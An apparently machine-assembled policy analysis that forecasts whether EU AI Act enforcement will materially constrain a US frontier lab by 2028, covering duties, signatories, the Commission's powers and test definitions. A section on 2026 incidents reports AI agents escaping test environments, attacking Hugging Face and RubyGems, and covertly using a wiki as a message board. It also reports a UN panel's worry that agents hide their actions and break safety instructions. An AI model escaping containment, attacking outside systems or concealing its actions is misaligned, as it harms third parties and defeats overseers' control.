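# Will EU enforcement of general-purpose AI rules materially constrain a US frontier lab by 2028?

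## What the EU rules require of general-purpose AI models

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of it concerns particular uses of AI, such as software for hiring or policing, but one chapter sets duties for the companies that supply general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to investigate those companies, fine them and order a model off the EU market. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) said the change made Brussels the world's top AI regulator.

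Most of the companies that build the most capable models are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI), along with Microsoft and Amazon, which build models of their own. Whether the European Commission's powers will materially constrain any of these labs by 2028 depends on enforcement, politics and the labs' own business decisions. All of these depend in turn on what the law requires, whom it applies to and when its requirements take effect.

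### Models, providers and the EU market

General-purpose AI models can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many different applications. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a research note for the European Parliament, gives OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 as examples. The European Commission also uses a rough numerical test, explained in the *General FAQ* on its guidelines. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, the usual measure of training effort) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. There are exceptions both for models that meet this test and for models that fail it. Frontier models are well above the compute threshold, since the presumption of systemic risk, discussed below, starts a hundred times higher. The guidelines are not binding, and only the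 Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system. The European Commission explains in its answers to companies' questions that a model becomes a system once a company adds components such as a user interface. For example, GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system. The Act has no separate category for AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. The model rules apply to the model inside the agent, and the system rules apply to the agent as a whole.

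A provider is a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, wherever the company is headquartered. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic as companies in scope. "Placing on the market" means making the model available in the EU for the first time. The Commission reads this broadly to include access through an API (the interface by which other companies' software calls a model), downloads, cloud services and integration into an application. A US lab therefore cannot avoid the rules by offering only a chatbot in the EU, because the law treats the model inside the chatbot as placed on the market too.

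A lab also can't easily pass the duties on to its customers. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Almost no European business adapting a frontier model will use that much, and any that did would have to document only its own changes.

The rules' territorial reach is unclear in two cases, one of which is internal use. According to the European Commission's question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model also counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Purely internal processes are exempt if they are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect people's rights, but this exemption does not extend to models with systemic risk. A lab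 that runs an unreleased frontier model in a European office might therefore owe the full set of duties. It is much less clear that a lab would owe them for a model that runs only in California.

The other edge case is a model that a lab sells only outside Europe. Suppose an American software firm builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that publishes a widely used guide to the Act, argues that the lab could still be in scope, because under Recital 97 the chapter on general-purpose models applies when a model forms part of a system. The institute concedes that this reading has yet to be confirmed in practice. If it is correct, keeping a model off the EU market may not be enough for a lab to avoid the rules.

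### The duties of every provider

Article 53 contains the basic duties. In the official consolidated text, the European Commission's *Article 53*, there are four:

- Technical documentation. The provider keeps an up-to-date file on the model and how the company trained and tested it, and hands the file to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, on request. The file has to cover the architecture, the data, the computing resources and the energy consumption.
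- Information for downstream developers. Companies that build the model into their own systems must receive enough documentation to understand what it can and cannot do, and to meet their own obligations under the Act.
- A copyright policy. The provider needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for detecting and respecting the reservations by which rights holders opt out of having their works mined for data.
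- A training-data summary. The provider publishes a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

Providers from outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a model on the market (Article 54). Every provider must cooperate with the Commission and the national authorities.

A company that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, with the weights and architecture public, is exempt from the two documentation duties and does not need a representative. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a training-data summary. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so it does not help a US lab that publishes the weights of a frontier model.

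For a large company, most of this is paperwork that takes staff time and requires some disclosure but doesn't change the product. The copyright policy and the public summary are more sensitive because they concern the sources of training data, which many labs prefer to say little about. Only the summary has to be public. The downstream documentation goes to business customers, and the technical documentation stays with the provider until the AI Office asks for it, under confidentiality rules that protect trade secrets. A journalist or a rival can therefore spot a missing summary, but a poor technical file will normally come to light only if the AI Office requests it.

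### The extra duties for systemic-risk models

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of its actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as posing systemic risk.

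The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the provision that sets the additional duties, which apply on top of those in Articles 53 and 54. These additional duties are closer to engineering than to documentation. The provider must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that arise from the model's development, release or use. It must track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office without undue delay. It must also protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on against theft and misuse.

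Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), reporting a Commission statement, lists cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights as the risks that providers must address. The legal text doesn't specify how much mitigation is enough for any of them, so the provider has to judge first, and then the Commission. A dispute between a lab and the AI Office is more likely to arise over that judgement than over missing paperwork.

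### The Code of Practice and who has signed it

The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out concrete steps for meeting these general duties. Independent experts drafted it with input from many interested parties, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright correspond to Article 53. The third chapter, on safety and security, corresponds to Article 55 and is relevant only to the few companies with systemic-risk models. The Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

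A company that signs the Code can point to it to show compliance, whereas any other provider must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance and persuade the Commission that they suffice. In guidelines quoted by the Future of Life Institute, the Commission commits to focusing its supervision of signatories on whether they follow the Code, and says they will enjoy "increased trust". Article 101 also requires the Commission to take commitments in a code into account when it sets a fine. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories were expected to face lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

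That expectation is reasonable, but the text does not guarantee it. Article 101 contains no fixed discount. The Code does not give a presumption of conformity either, so following it does not in itself prove that a company obeys the law. European harmonised standards will give that presumption once they exist, to the extent that they cover the duties. Signing also gives the AI Office a detailed list of things to check. It probably makes a hostile case less likely but does not rule one out.

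Five US frontier labs have signed the whole Code: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed all five in September 2026. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta has not signed. When the Commission announced the first 26 signatories in August 2025, Kroet (2025) reported Meta's view that the Code restricts innovation and that Europe was on the wrong path. The list of full signatories has since shrunk to 21, but none of the US labs that signed at the start has dropped off it.

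The labs' public conduct fits the list. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that, on the eve of enforcement, OpenAI set out how its safety, security and transparency work follows the Code. *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* (De Biase, 2026) reported the same week that Meta had accepted a European code of practice, but that is a separate code on labelling AI-generated content. More than 180 organisations have signed the labelling code, and signing it does not change Meta's position on general-purpose models.

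Refusing to sign the Code is lawful, and Meta has the same duties as its competitors. In practice, however, Meta has to make its own case that it meets each duty, and the Commission has to assess that case without the Code, which it uses to assess the others.

### The timetable

The duties for general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2025 for models placed on the market from that day on. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

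The year between the first two dates was an adjustment period. The AI Office offered to work closely with signatories of the Code, and promised to treat them as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. That promise has now lapsed. The European Commission says that from 2 August 2026 it "will enforce full compliance", with fines if necessary.

The second date matters most for a forecast because it leaves 17 months of enforcement before 2028 begins and 29 before it ends. The third date matters less because its grace period covers only models released before August 2025. Newer models have no grace period, and frontier labs replace their leading models so quickly that few of the older ones will still be central to anyone's business in 2027.

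### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act for the first time, through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament voted on it on 16 June, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). That was six days before the Commission's powers over general-purpose models began, and the timing has encouraged a belief that the EU delayed the whole AI Act.

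The Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, which are a different part of the law. These systems are used for sensitive purposes such as recruitment or law enforcement, or serve as safety components in regulated products. The rules for sensitive purposes now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The regulation also gives companies whose generative systems were already on the market four extra months, until early December 2026, to start marking AI-made content in machine-readable form.

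The Omnibus left the dates and nearly all the wording of the rules for general-purpose models unchanged. The Commission's consolidated text marks the passages that the Omnibus altered, and it marks none in Article 53, Article 93 (measures) or Article 101 (fines). Two changes to nearby provisions do affect the labs.

One change is that the Commission can no longer approve a code of practice by implementing act, a formal legal instrument. Providers can now rely on a code once it has been assessed as adequate. The recital that explains the change also confirms that codes have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity. Little changes in practice for the labs that signed.

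The other is larger and concerns AI systems. The AI Office alone now supervises systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group makes both. It also supervises AI systems within very large online platforms and search engines, the services under the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act. Some exceptions remain, for instance where a specialised authority already oversees a sector. Within this remit, the AI Office can demand information, inspect premises, make a company's commitments binding, and impose fines and periodic penalties.

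So the AI Office now supervises both the models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini, and the apps built on them, such as ChatGPT and the Gemini app, under two sets of provisions. The Omnibus also added a ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, including systems whose makers have failed to take reasonable precautions against it. If the AI Office fined a US lab over its chatbot under that ban, or over missing labels on generated images, the fine would fall under the AI Act but would not be enforcement of the general-purpose model rules. A forecast about those rules should therefore not count it.

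### The Commission's four powers

The Commission alone enforces the model rules, through the AI Office. National authorities enforce most other parts of the Act but cannot fine a lab for breaching Article 53 or 55. The Commission's powers come from four articles of the Act.

| Article | Power | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Information | Demand the model's documentation and any other information it needs |
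| 92 | Evaluation | Test the model, itself or through independent experts, and require access to it |
| 93 | Measures | Request steps to comply, mitigation of systemic risk, or restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model |
| 101 | Fines | Impose up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The fourth power, to impose fines, backs up the other three. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules. It can also fine a provider for ignoring a request for information, answering it misleadingly, refusing access for an evaluation, or failing to carry out a measure. A lab could thus be fined for obstruction even if its model complied with the Act. The European Commission's *Article 93* describes these measures as "requests", but a provider that ignores one can be fined.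 The same article lets the AI Office begin with a structured dialogue and lets the provider of a systemic-risk model offer commitments instead. Before imposing any fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the reply.

Others can push the Commission to act. A company that has built a lab's model into its own system, known as a downstream provider, may lodge a complaint. It is well placed to do so because it has part of the documentation and knows how the model behaves in use. National market surveillance authorities may ask the Commission to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93 when their own work requires it. The Future of Life Institute suggests that private individuals could also reach the Commission through these authorities, since anyone may complain to a national authority about a suspected breach of the Act and the authority must take the complaint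 into account. No one has yet tested whether this covers complaints about models as well as systems.

The quickest route is a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts selected by the Commission. The panel can issue one by simple majority, warning that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or should have systemic-risk status. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93, and it may decline.

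## Defining "materially constrained by 2028"

The Commission's powers range from requesting documents to recalling a model, and almost any use of them could be called a constraint on a lab. A forecast needs a narrower question that a neutral judge could settle afterwards from public evidence. The question here is whether the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models will have had a material effect on at least one US frontier lab by the deadline. To answer it, the judge needs to know which effects are material, when the deadline falls, and what links an effect to these rules.

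### Action, decision and constraint

News about "EU enforcement" covers events of very different weight, which fall into three levels:

- Enforcement action. The Commission takes a formal step to investigate a lab. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure for these cases, lists such steps: requests for information, requests for access to a model, invitations to a structured dialogue and the opening of proceedings. Preliminary findings belong here too, because the lab can still answer them and the Commission can still drop the case.
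- Binding decision. The Commission imposes a fine of any size, orders a measure, or makes a lab's commitments binding. A decision demanding access to a model also binds the lab, but it only serves to gather evidence, so it counts as an enforcement action.
- Material constraint. The rules affect a lab's finances, its products in the EU or its development work enough to pass one of the tests below.

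A forecast about enforcement actions would leave little to predict. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was already questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November 2026. Formal proceedings could follow in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026).

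The levels can occur out of order. A case can run for years and end without a decision. The Commission can also use an urgent interim order to keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings, if it finds an apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage. And a lab can hold a model back from Europe without any contact with the Commission. This counts as a possible constraint because enforcement works partly through the threat of it. Readers who want to count only the results of Commission decisions can use the stricter variant below.

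### The three tests

A material constraint exists if any one of these has happened to a US frontier lab:

- Fine test. The Commission fines the lab at least 1% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching the general-purpose AI rules.
- Availability test. A frontier model or major feature is unavailable in the EU for at least 90 days, either by order or because of a company choice that the company or the Commission attributes to these rules.
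- Development test. An order, a commitment or a duty under these rules demonstrably delays or changes the training, release or safeguards of a frontier model for at least 90 days.

The 1% threshold is a third of the legal maximum. The Act has no scale of fines, but a fine that large would suggest the Commission took the breach seriously. Using a percentage rather than a fixed sum also allows the same test for Google and for much smaller companies.

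The base is turnover in the preceding financial year, as it is for the cap in Article 101. The choice of year matters a great deal for a fast-growing lab. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). One per cent of those half-year figures is $163 million and $11.6 million, respectively. A judge should use the turnover figure in the Commission's decision or, if the Commission does not publish one, the company's accounts for the preceding financial year.

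A company growing that fast could pay 1% of last year's revenue without changing its plans, so the fine test measures the seriousness of the Commission's finding more than the financial harm to the lab. Despite this weakness, the test belongs in the definition because the fine comes with a finding that the lab broke the law, and a lab that keeps breaking it risks another fine.

For the availability test, the 90 days start when the lab withdraws a product from the EU, or when it makes a new one generally available in the United States but not in the EU. They end when ordinary EU customers can use the product. A preview for a few selected American partners doesn't start the 90 days, since most Americans can't use it either. A major feature is one that the lab presents as a main part of a product launch. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September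 2026 the Commission declined to say which model versions were available in the EU, so the judge will have to rely on the labs' own release notes and lists of supported countries.

The development test is the hardest of the three to judge. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* says signatories to the Code of Practice must finish a full assessment and mitigation of systemic risks two weeks before they place a model on the EU market, and may go ahead only if they find the remaining risk acceptable. A two-week wait is far below the threshold. But a lab that found the risk unacceptable might need months to reduce it, and in that case the duty alone would have delayed the release.

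Changes to safeguards need an extra condition, because a new safeguard usually stays in place and would meet the 90-day threshold almost automatically. Such a change counts only if it alters what the model will do for users, who can use it, or how the lab protects it from theft and misuse, and if it is large enough for the lab's release documents or the Commission's decision to describe it. Additional paperwork, reporting or testing counts only if it delays or changes a model.

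### Why 90 days

Two events of 2026 show how much disruption a frontier lab can meet without any help from the EU.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its models, Mythos and Fable. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the step unprecedented. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company suspended both models for everyone (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It ended the order on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls*), and Anthropic had restored access by 1 July.

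The same action by the Commission in the EU would have been a binding decision of the most severe kind. But the models would have been unavailable for only about 19 days, so the event would have fallen well short of the availability test. The lasting effect on Anthropic's position was also small. Bove judged that the models' return put the frontier back where it had been two weeks earlier. Some readers will still find the test's result wrong, since an order that switches off a lab's best products is plainly serious. Anthropic also promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release. A similar promise to the Commission would pass the development test only if it later delayed or changed a model for 90 days.

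The other event was Anthropic's own choice. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if the company is not satisfied with its progress on safety by then (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees to projects such as alignment. Customers kept the models they already had. The delay would fail the development test because the EU had no announced part in the decision and because six weeks is less than half of 90 days.

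Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that a security breach in the summer forced his company to pause training as well, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A threshold of a few weeks would therefore include disruptions of a size that labs already suffer, or choose, for reasons other than EU enforcement.

Amodei's defence of the six-week delay helps to justify a 90-day threshold. He called the delay substantial because US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, a lab that loses 90 days loses most or all of a typical lead over its closest rival. Ninety days is also about one financial quarter, long enough for a lost market to show up in a company's accounts. But Amodei considers even six weeks a real sacrifice, which could support a lower threshold. The choice of 90 days is a judgement, and forecasters should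 know how much their answer depends on it.

| | Looser variant | Working tests | Stricter variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine, as a share of worldwide annual turnover | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
| Model or major feature unavailable in the EU | 30 days | 90 days | 180 days |
| Delay or change to training, release or safeguards | 30 days | 90 days | 180 days |
| Effects without a binding decision against the lab | Count | Count | Do not count |

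Under the looser variant, a six-week delay like Anthropic's would count if the EU rules had caused it. A 19-day suspension would still not.

### Two readings of "by 2028"

Read strictly, "by 2028" means before 1 January 2028, but many people use it to mean by 31 December 2028. Both readings are reasonable, so every estimate needs an early and a late deadline. As of early December 2026, the early deadline is almost 13 months away and the late one almost 25.

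The extra year matters most for fines. Before it can fine a lab, the Commission has to open proceedings, set out its preliminary findings, give the lab at least 21 days to reply, let the lab's lawyers see the file, and write a decision that will withstand a court challenge. The procedure doesn't require it to move quickly. It can impose a fine up to five years after a breach ends, and each investigative step restarts that period, up to an overall limit of ten years. A forecast of no fine by the early deadline therefore doesn't rule out a large fine later.

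The deadline matters less for withholding, because a company can withhold a product on any day. But the full 90 days must pass by the deadline, so withholding has to begin by 3 October 2027 to count for the early deadline and by 3 October 2028 for the late one.

### What ties an effect to these rules

Labs often delay and redesign models for reasons unrelated to the EU, so the judge needs a rule for deciding when the EU was responsible. An effect counts if the company or the Commission attributes it, publicly and on the record, to the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models or to a step the Commission took under them. The statement can appear in a decision, a press release, a company announcement, a court document or a filing to investors. Claims by anonymous officials and inferences by analysts are not enough.

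Company statements have to count because they may be the only evidence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* pointed out that the US government never published its June order to Anthropic. The public learned of it from the company. However, a lab that wants to make the law look bad might blame Brussels for a delay caused by a chip shortage. A judge can't know the lab's motives, and should accept its statement unless its own documents contradict it.

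The judge needs a statement that the company has delayed, changed or withheld a particular model or feature. General warnings to investors do not count, because they describe what might happen and lawyers write them to protect the company. Bloomberg Government's *From Meta to Airbnb, Companies Flag Risks Dealing With EU AI Act* (2025) reports that more than 70 listed US companies, including Meta, had warned investors by March 2025 that the AI Act could bring heavy costs or force them to alter their products.

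A few awkward cases need settling in advance.

A lab will almost certainly appeal against a large fine, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it. The fine counts from the day the Commission adopts its decision, but stops counting if the Court cuts it below 1% before the deadline. Later judgments do not change the result. Unpaid fines count, even though they arguably do not yet constrain the lab, because the result of a test limited to final fines would depend mostly on how quickly the Court rules.

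A fine on a French or Chinese developer does not count, however large. It would still be evidence of how the Commission treats a given breach, and so a reason to raise or lower the estimate for US labs.

Action under the DSA, the DMA or privacy law does not count either, even if it concerns the same chatbot. Companies have cited those laws when keeping earlier products out of the EU, so if a lab blames only "European regulation", the judge should not assume it means the AI Act. A decision that rests on several laws counts only if the part based on the general-purpose AI rules would pass a test on its own.

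Many delays will have several causes. Suppose a model reaches Europe five months late because of the AI Act, a lack of computing capacity and slow translation. The delay counts if the Act caused at least 90 days of it. If no one can tell how much of the delay each cause produced, it counts only if the company or the Commission names the Act as the main reason.

The last difficulty is telling whether the lab would have made a change anyway. Anthropic said the Code of Practice advances principles the company has long championed, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asks for legal requirements on risk assessment and outside testing. When a company with those views assesses risks before a release, the EU has probably changed little. Passing the development test requires evidence that the rules changed what the lab did, such as an earlier plan that it dropped or a safeguard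 that it applies only in Europe.

### Six invented events

These invented cases show how the rules work together.

| Invented event | Commission step | Material constraint? |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission opens proceedings against a US lab in March 2027 and sends preliminary findings a year later. It has not decided the case by the end of 2028. | Enforcement action | No |
| In November 2027 the Commission fines a US lab 0.6% of turnover for an inadequate training-data summary. | Binding decision | No (yes in the looser variant) |
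| In February 2028 the Commission fines a US lab 1.4% of turnover for poor risk assessment, and the lab appeals. | Binding decision | Only by the late deadline |
| A lab launches its best model in the US on 10 May 2027 and in the EU on 20 September. It says it needed the time for the AI Act's risk assessment. | None | Yes, by both deadlines |
| An interim order takes a model off the EU market in April 2027. The model returns after 40 days with a stronger filter against cyberattacks, which the Commission demanded and the lab keeps. | Binding decision | Yes, by both deadlines |
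| A lab keeps a new assistant feature out of the EU throughout 2027 and blames the DMA and privacy law. | None | No |

The interim order is the least obvious of these cases. Forty days off the market fails the availability test. But the lab also added a filter that changes what the model will do for users, and it would not have done so without the order. The event therefore passes the development test once the filter has been in place for 90 days. If the lab had persuaded the Commission to lift the order without changing the model, the order would not have counted.

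The late European launch passes even though the Commission did nothing, because the gap is 133 days and the company gives the AI Act as its reason. It would fail the stricter variant, which requires a binding decision. The two-year investigation doesn't count, because the judge would have no specific delay, change or fine to point to. This is true even though the investigation might take up far more legal fees and management time than the late launch, and might make the lab more careful in ways that no outsider can document.

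## What the Commission has done since August 2026

By early December 2026 the Commission had publicly used only the first of its four powers, which lets it demand information. In August it had written to more than 30 companies, and in the autumn it had written to OpenAI and Anthropic about specific incidents. It was reading the two labs' replies. It had not opened formal proceedings against any US lab, though press reports suggested it soon would.

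### The August requests

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), a press release published just before the powers took effect, announced three ways to pass information to the AI Office: a complaint tool for the AI systems the Office supervises, a channel for downstream providers, and a whistleblower tool for people who work with a model's provider. The whistleblower tool may matter most for frontier labs, because outsiders may never learn of a safety failure inside a company.

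The first formal requests for information followed about three weeks later. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. According to Mätzler, they were titled "Simple request for information", and providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. A Commission spokesman quoted in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 26 August 2026) confirmed that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests.

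Mätzler's date for the requests is the best available. Forkast, a news site, says the AI Office issued them on 29 August, but that can't be right for the first batch if Borak was already reporting on it three days earlier.

The sources also differ on who received the requests. Forkast names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But the Commission published no list, and *More than 30 AI companies were covered*, a news report from the time, notes that the Commission did not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic were included. Cornelißen, citing the news agency Agence Europe, adds that the requests went mainly to firms that were not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. OpenAI and Anthropic were already in contact with it. But on 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world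 (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

These accounts are compatible if the Commission sent different questions to different companies. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier described two strands, one on safety and security and one on copyright and transparency. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* treats the copyright requests to the 30-odd companies as a separate set. Mätzler's detail about Article 55 suggests that some recipients had systemic-risk models, and many companies with such models are American. At least one US frontier lab therefore very probably received a request in August, but the Commission has not confirmed which.

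The copyright rules have received little attention, but they could lead to a separate case. Meta and xAI are the most exposed because neither has signed the Code's chapters on transparency and copyright. A case about a missing or sparse training-data summary would avoid the current legal dispute over the safety incidents.

### The summer incidents

In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and entered other organisations' systems. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Stanciuc (2026) summarises both disclosures in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A UN News story republished by Global Issues, *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as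 AI agents advance* (2026), places the Hugging Face breach between May and July.

Two more OpenAI incidents came to light in September. On 5 September, the company confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. On 11 September, researchers described a May attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, which distributes software packages. The Graz incident has the clearest link to an EU country, though it seems minor compared with the breach of Hugging Face.

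The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI soon gave its view of the Hugging Face breach. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced an assessment by 40 experts from around the world. The immediate lesson they drew concerned a lapse in basic cybersecurity, but they were more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing.

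The lapse in cybersecurity is easier for a regulator to act on, because the AI Office can compare a lab's security with recognised practice and with the lab's own promises. Showing that a training method was unlawful would be much harder, since there is no agreed method for preventing the behaviour that worries the UN panel.

### From a recall warning to questions for two labs

The Commission's public tone hardened in September. On 7 September it confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the Graz wiki. On 11 September, when a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents, Regnier said providers should get their house in order. He added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

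Cornelißen considers it new for the Commission to mention a recall in connection with specific incidents. But Regnier was describing powers the Act already contains, and he announced no step against any model. His remark is weak evidence that a recall is coming and better evidence that the Commission thought the AI Act covered the incidents, though some lawyers dispute that it did.

Two US labs were also cooperating with the EU. By 10 September its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. If the labs keep giving EU bodies access to their models, the Commission will have less need to demand it formally.

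On 9 October Virkkunen met the Scientific Panel, the 60 experts who can send qualified alerts to the AI Office. The European Commission lists three subjects for the special meeting: incidents in which developers lost control of models, how well people can follow what a model is doing (monitorability), and AI systems helping to build better AI systems (recursive self-improvement). According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting, the experts warned that leading labs had inadequate security and safety practices and that many incidents might go unreported.

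The same day, Virkkunen said publicly that the EU's existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). That makes it harder for the Commission to defend taking no action over the year's best-known incidents, because critics could then question her claim.

She said in a speech in Dublin on 14 October that the AI Office had started enforcing the rules and had asked companies about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. She named no companies. Euronews reported the same day that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer incidents because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

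The Commission has since confirmed the main point. In the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, it says that it sent requests to both companies about loss-of-control incidents and that the panel contributed questions after 9 October. It asked the labs about:

- all instances in which their models had breached containment;
- whether any of these had affected the EU;
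- what the labs had since changed in their risk assessment and in their safety and security practices.

The exact date of these requests is unconfirmed. Only five days separate the panel's special meeting from the Euronews report, so either the experts supplied their questions very quickly or the AI Office sent a follow-up later.

The request for all instances also covers incidents that are not public, so a lab that answers fully may give the AI Office evidence of failures no one else knows about. If the lab leaves something out, it risks a fine for an incomplete answer, and a whistleblower could expose the omission.

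### Requests are not proceedings

Several outlets reported the October requests as the start of a formal case. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said in its headline that the Commission had launched an investigation into Anthropic and OpenAI. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) said the EU "is investigating" the two companies, and other outlets repeated the phrase.

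That is misleading in law, although it is fair in everyday language because the AI Office was plainly looking into what had happened. A request for information does not open formal proceedings, which require a separate decision. The Commission can send a request without suspecting the recipient of anything, as it presumably did with most of the 30 companies in August. A forecaster who believed that the Commission had opened proceedings in October would expect preliminary findings too early, and might treat a question about whether it will open any as already settled.

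Stanciuc quotes a Commission spokesperson as telling Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing both companies' replies.

That statement appeared in a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission could open them in December, though the decision might slip to January. As of 6 December, the date of Stanciuc's article, the Commission had not announced that it had opened proceedings.

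The report and the official statement can both be true, because the Commission can assess replies while drafting a decision to open a case. But the timing comes from anonymous sources, and the Commission has not confirmed that it intends to open a case.

### Does the research exemption cover the incidents?

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before it is placed on the market or put into service. Euronews reported that the incidents took place during testing, before the models were on the EU market. If so, the labs have a strong opening argument that the exemption covers the incidents.

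Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, made that argument to Euronews. He said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that its drafters never envisaged agents escaping from tests. He also thought it was a stretch to say that an agent had been put into service because it had escaped. That is a good point about the wording, because putting a system into service means supplying it for use, and a lab that loses control of an agent has not supplied it to anyone.

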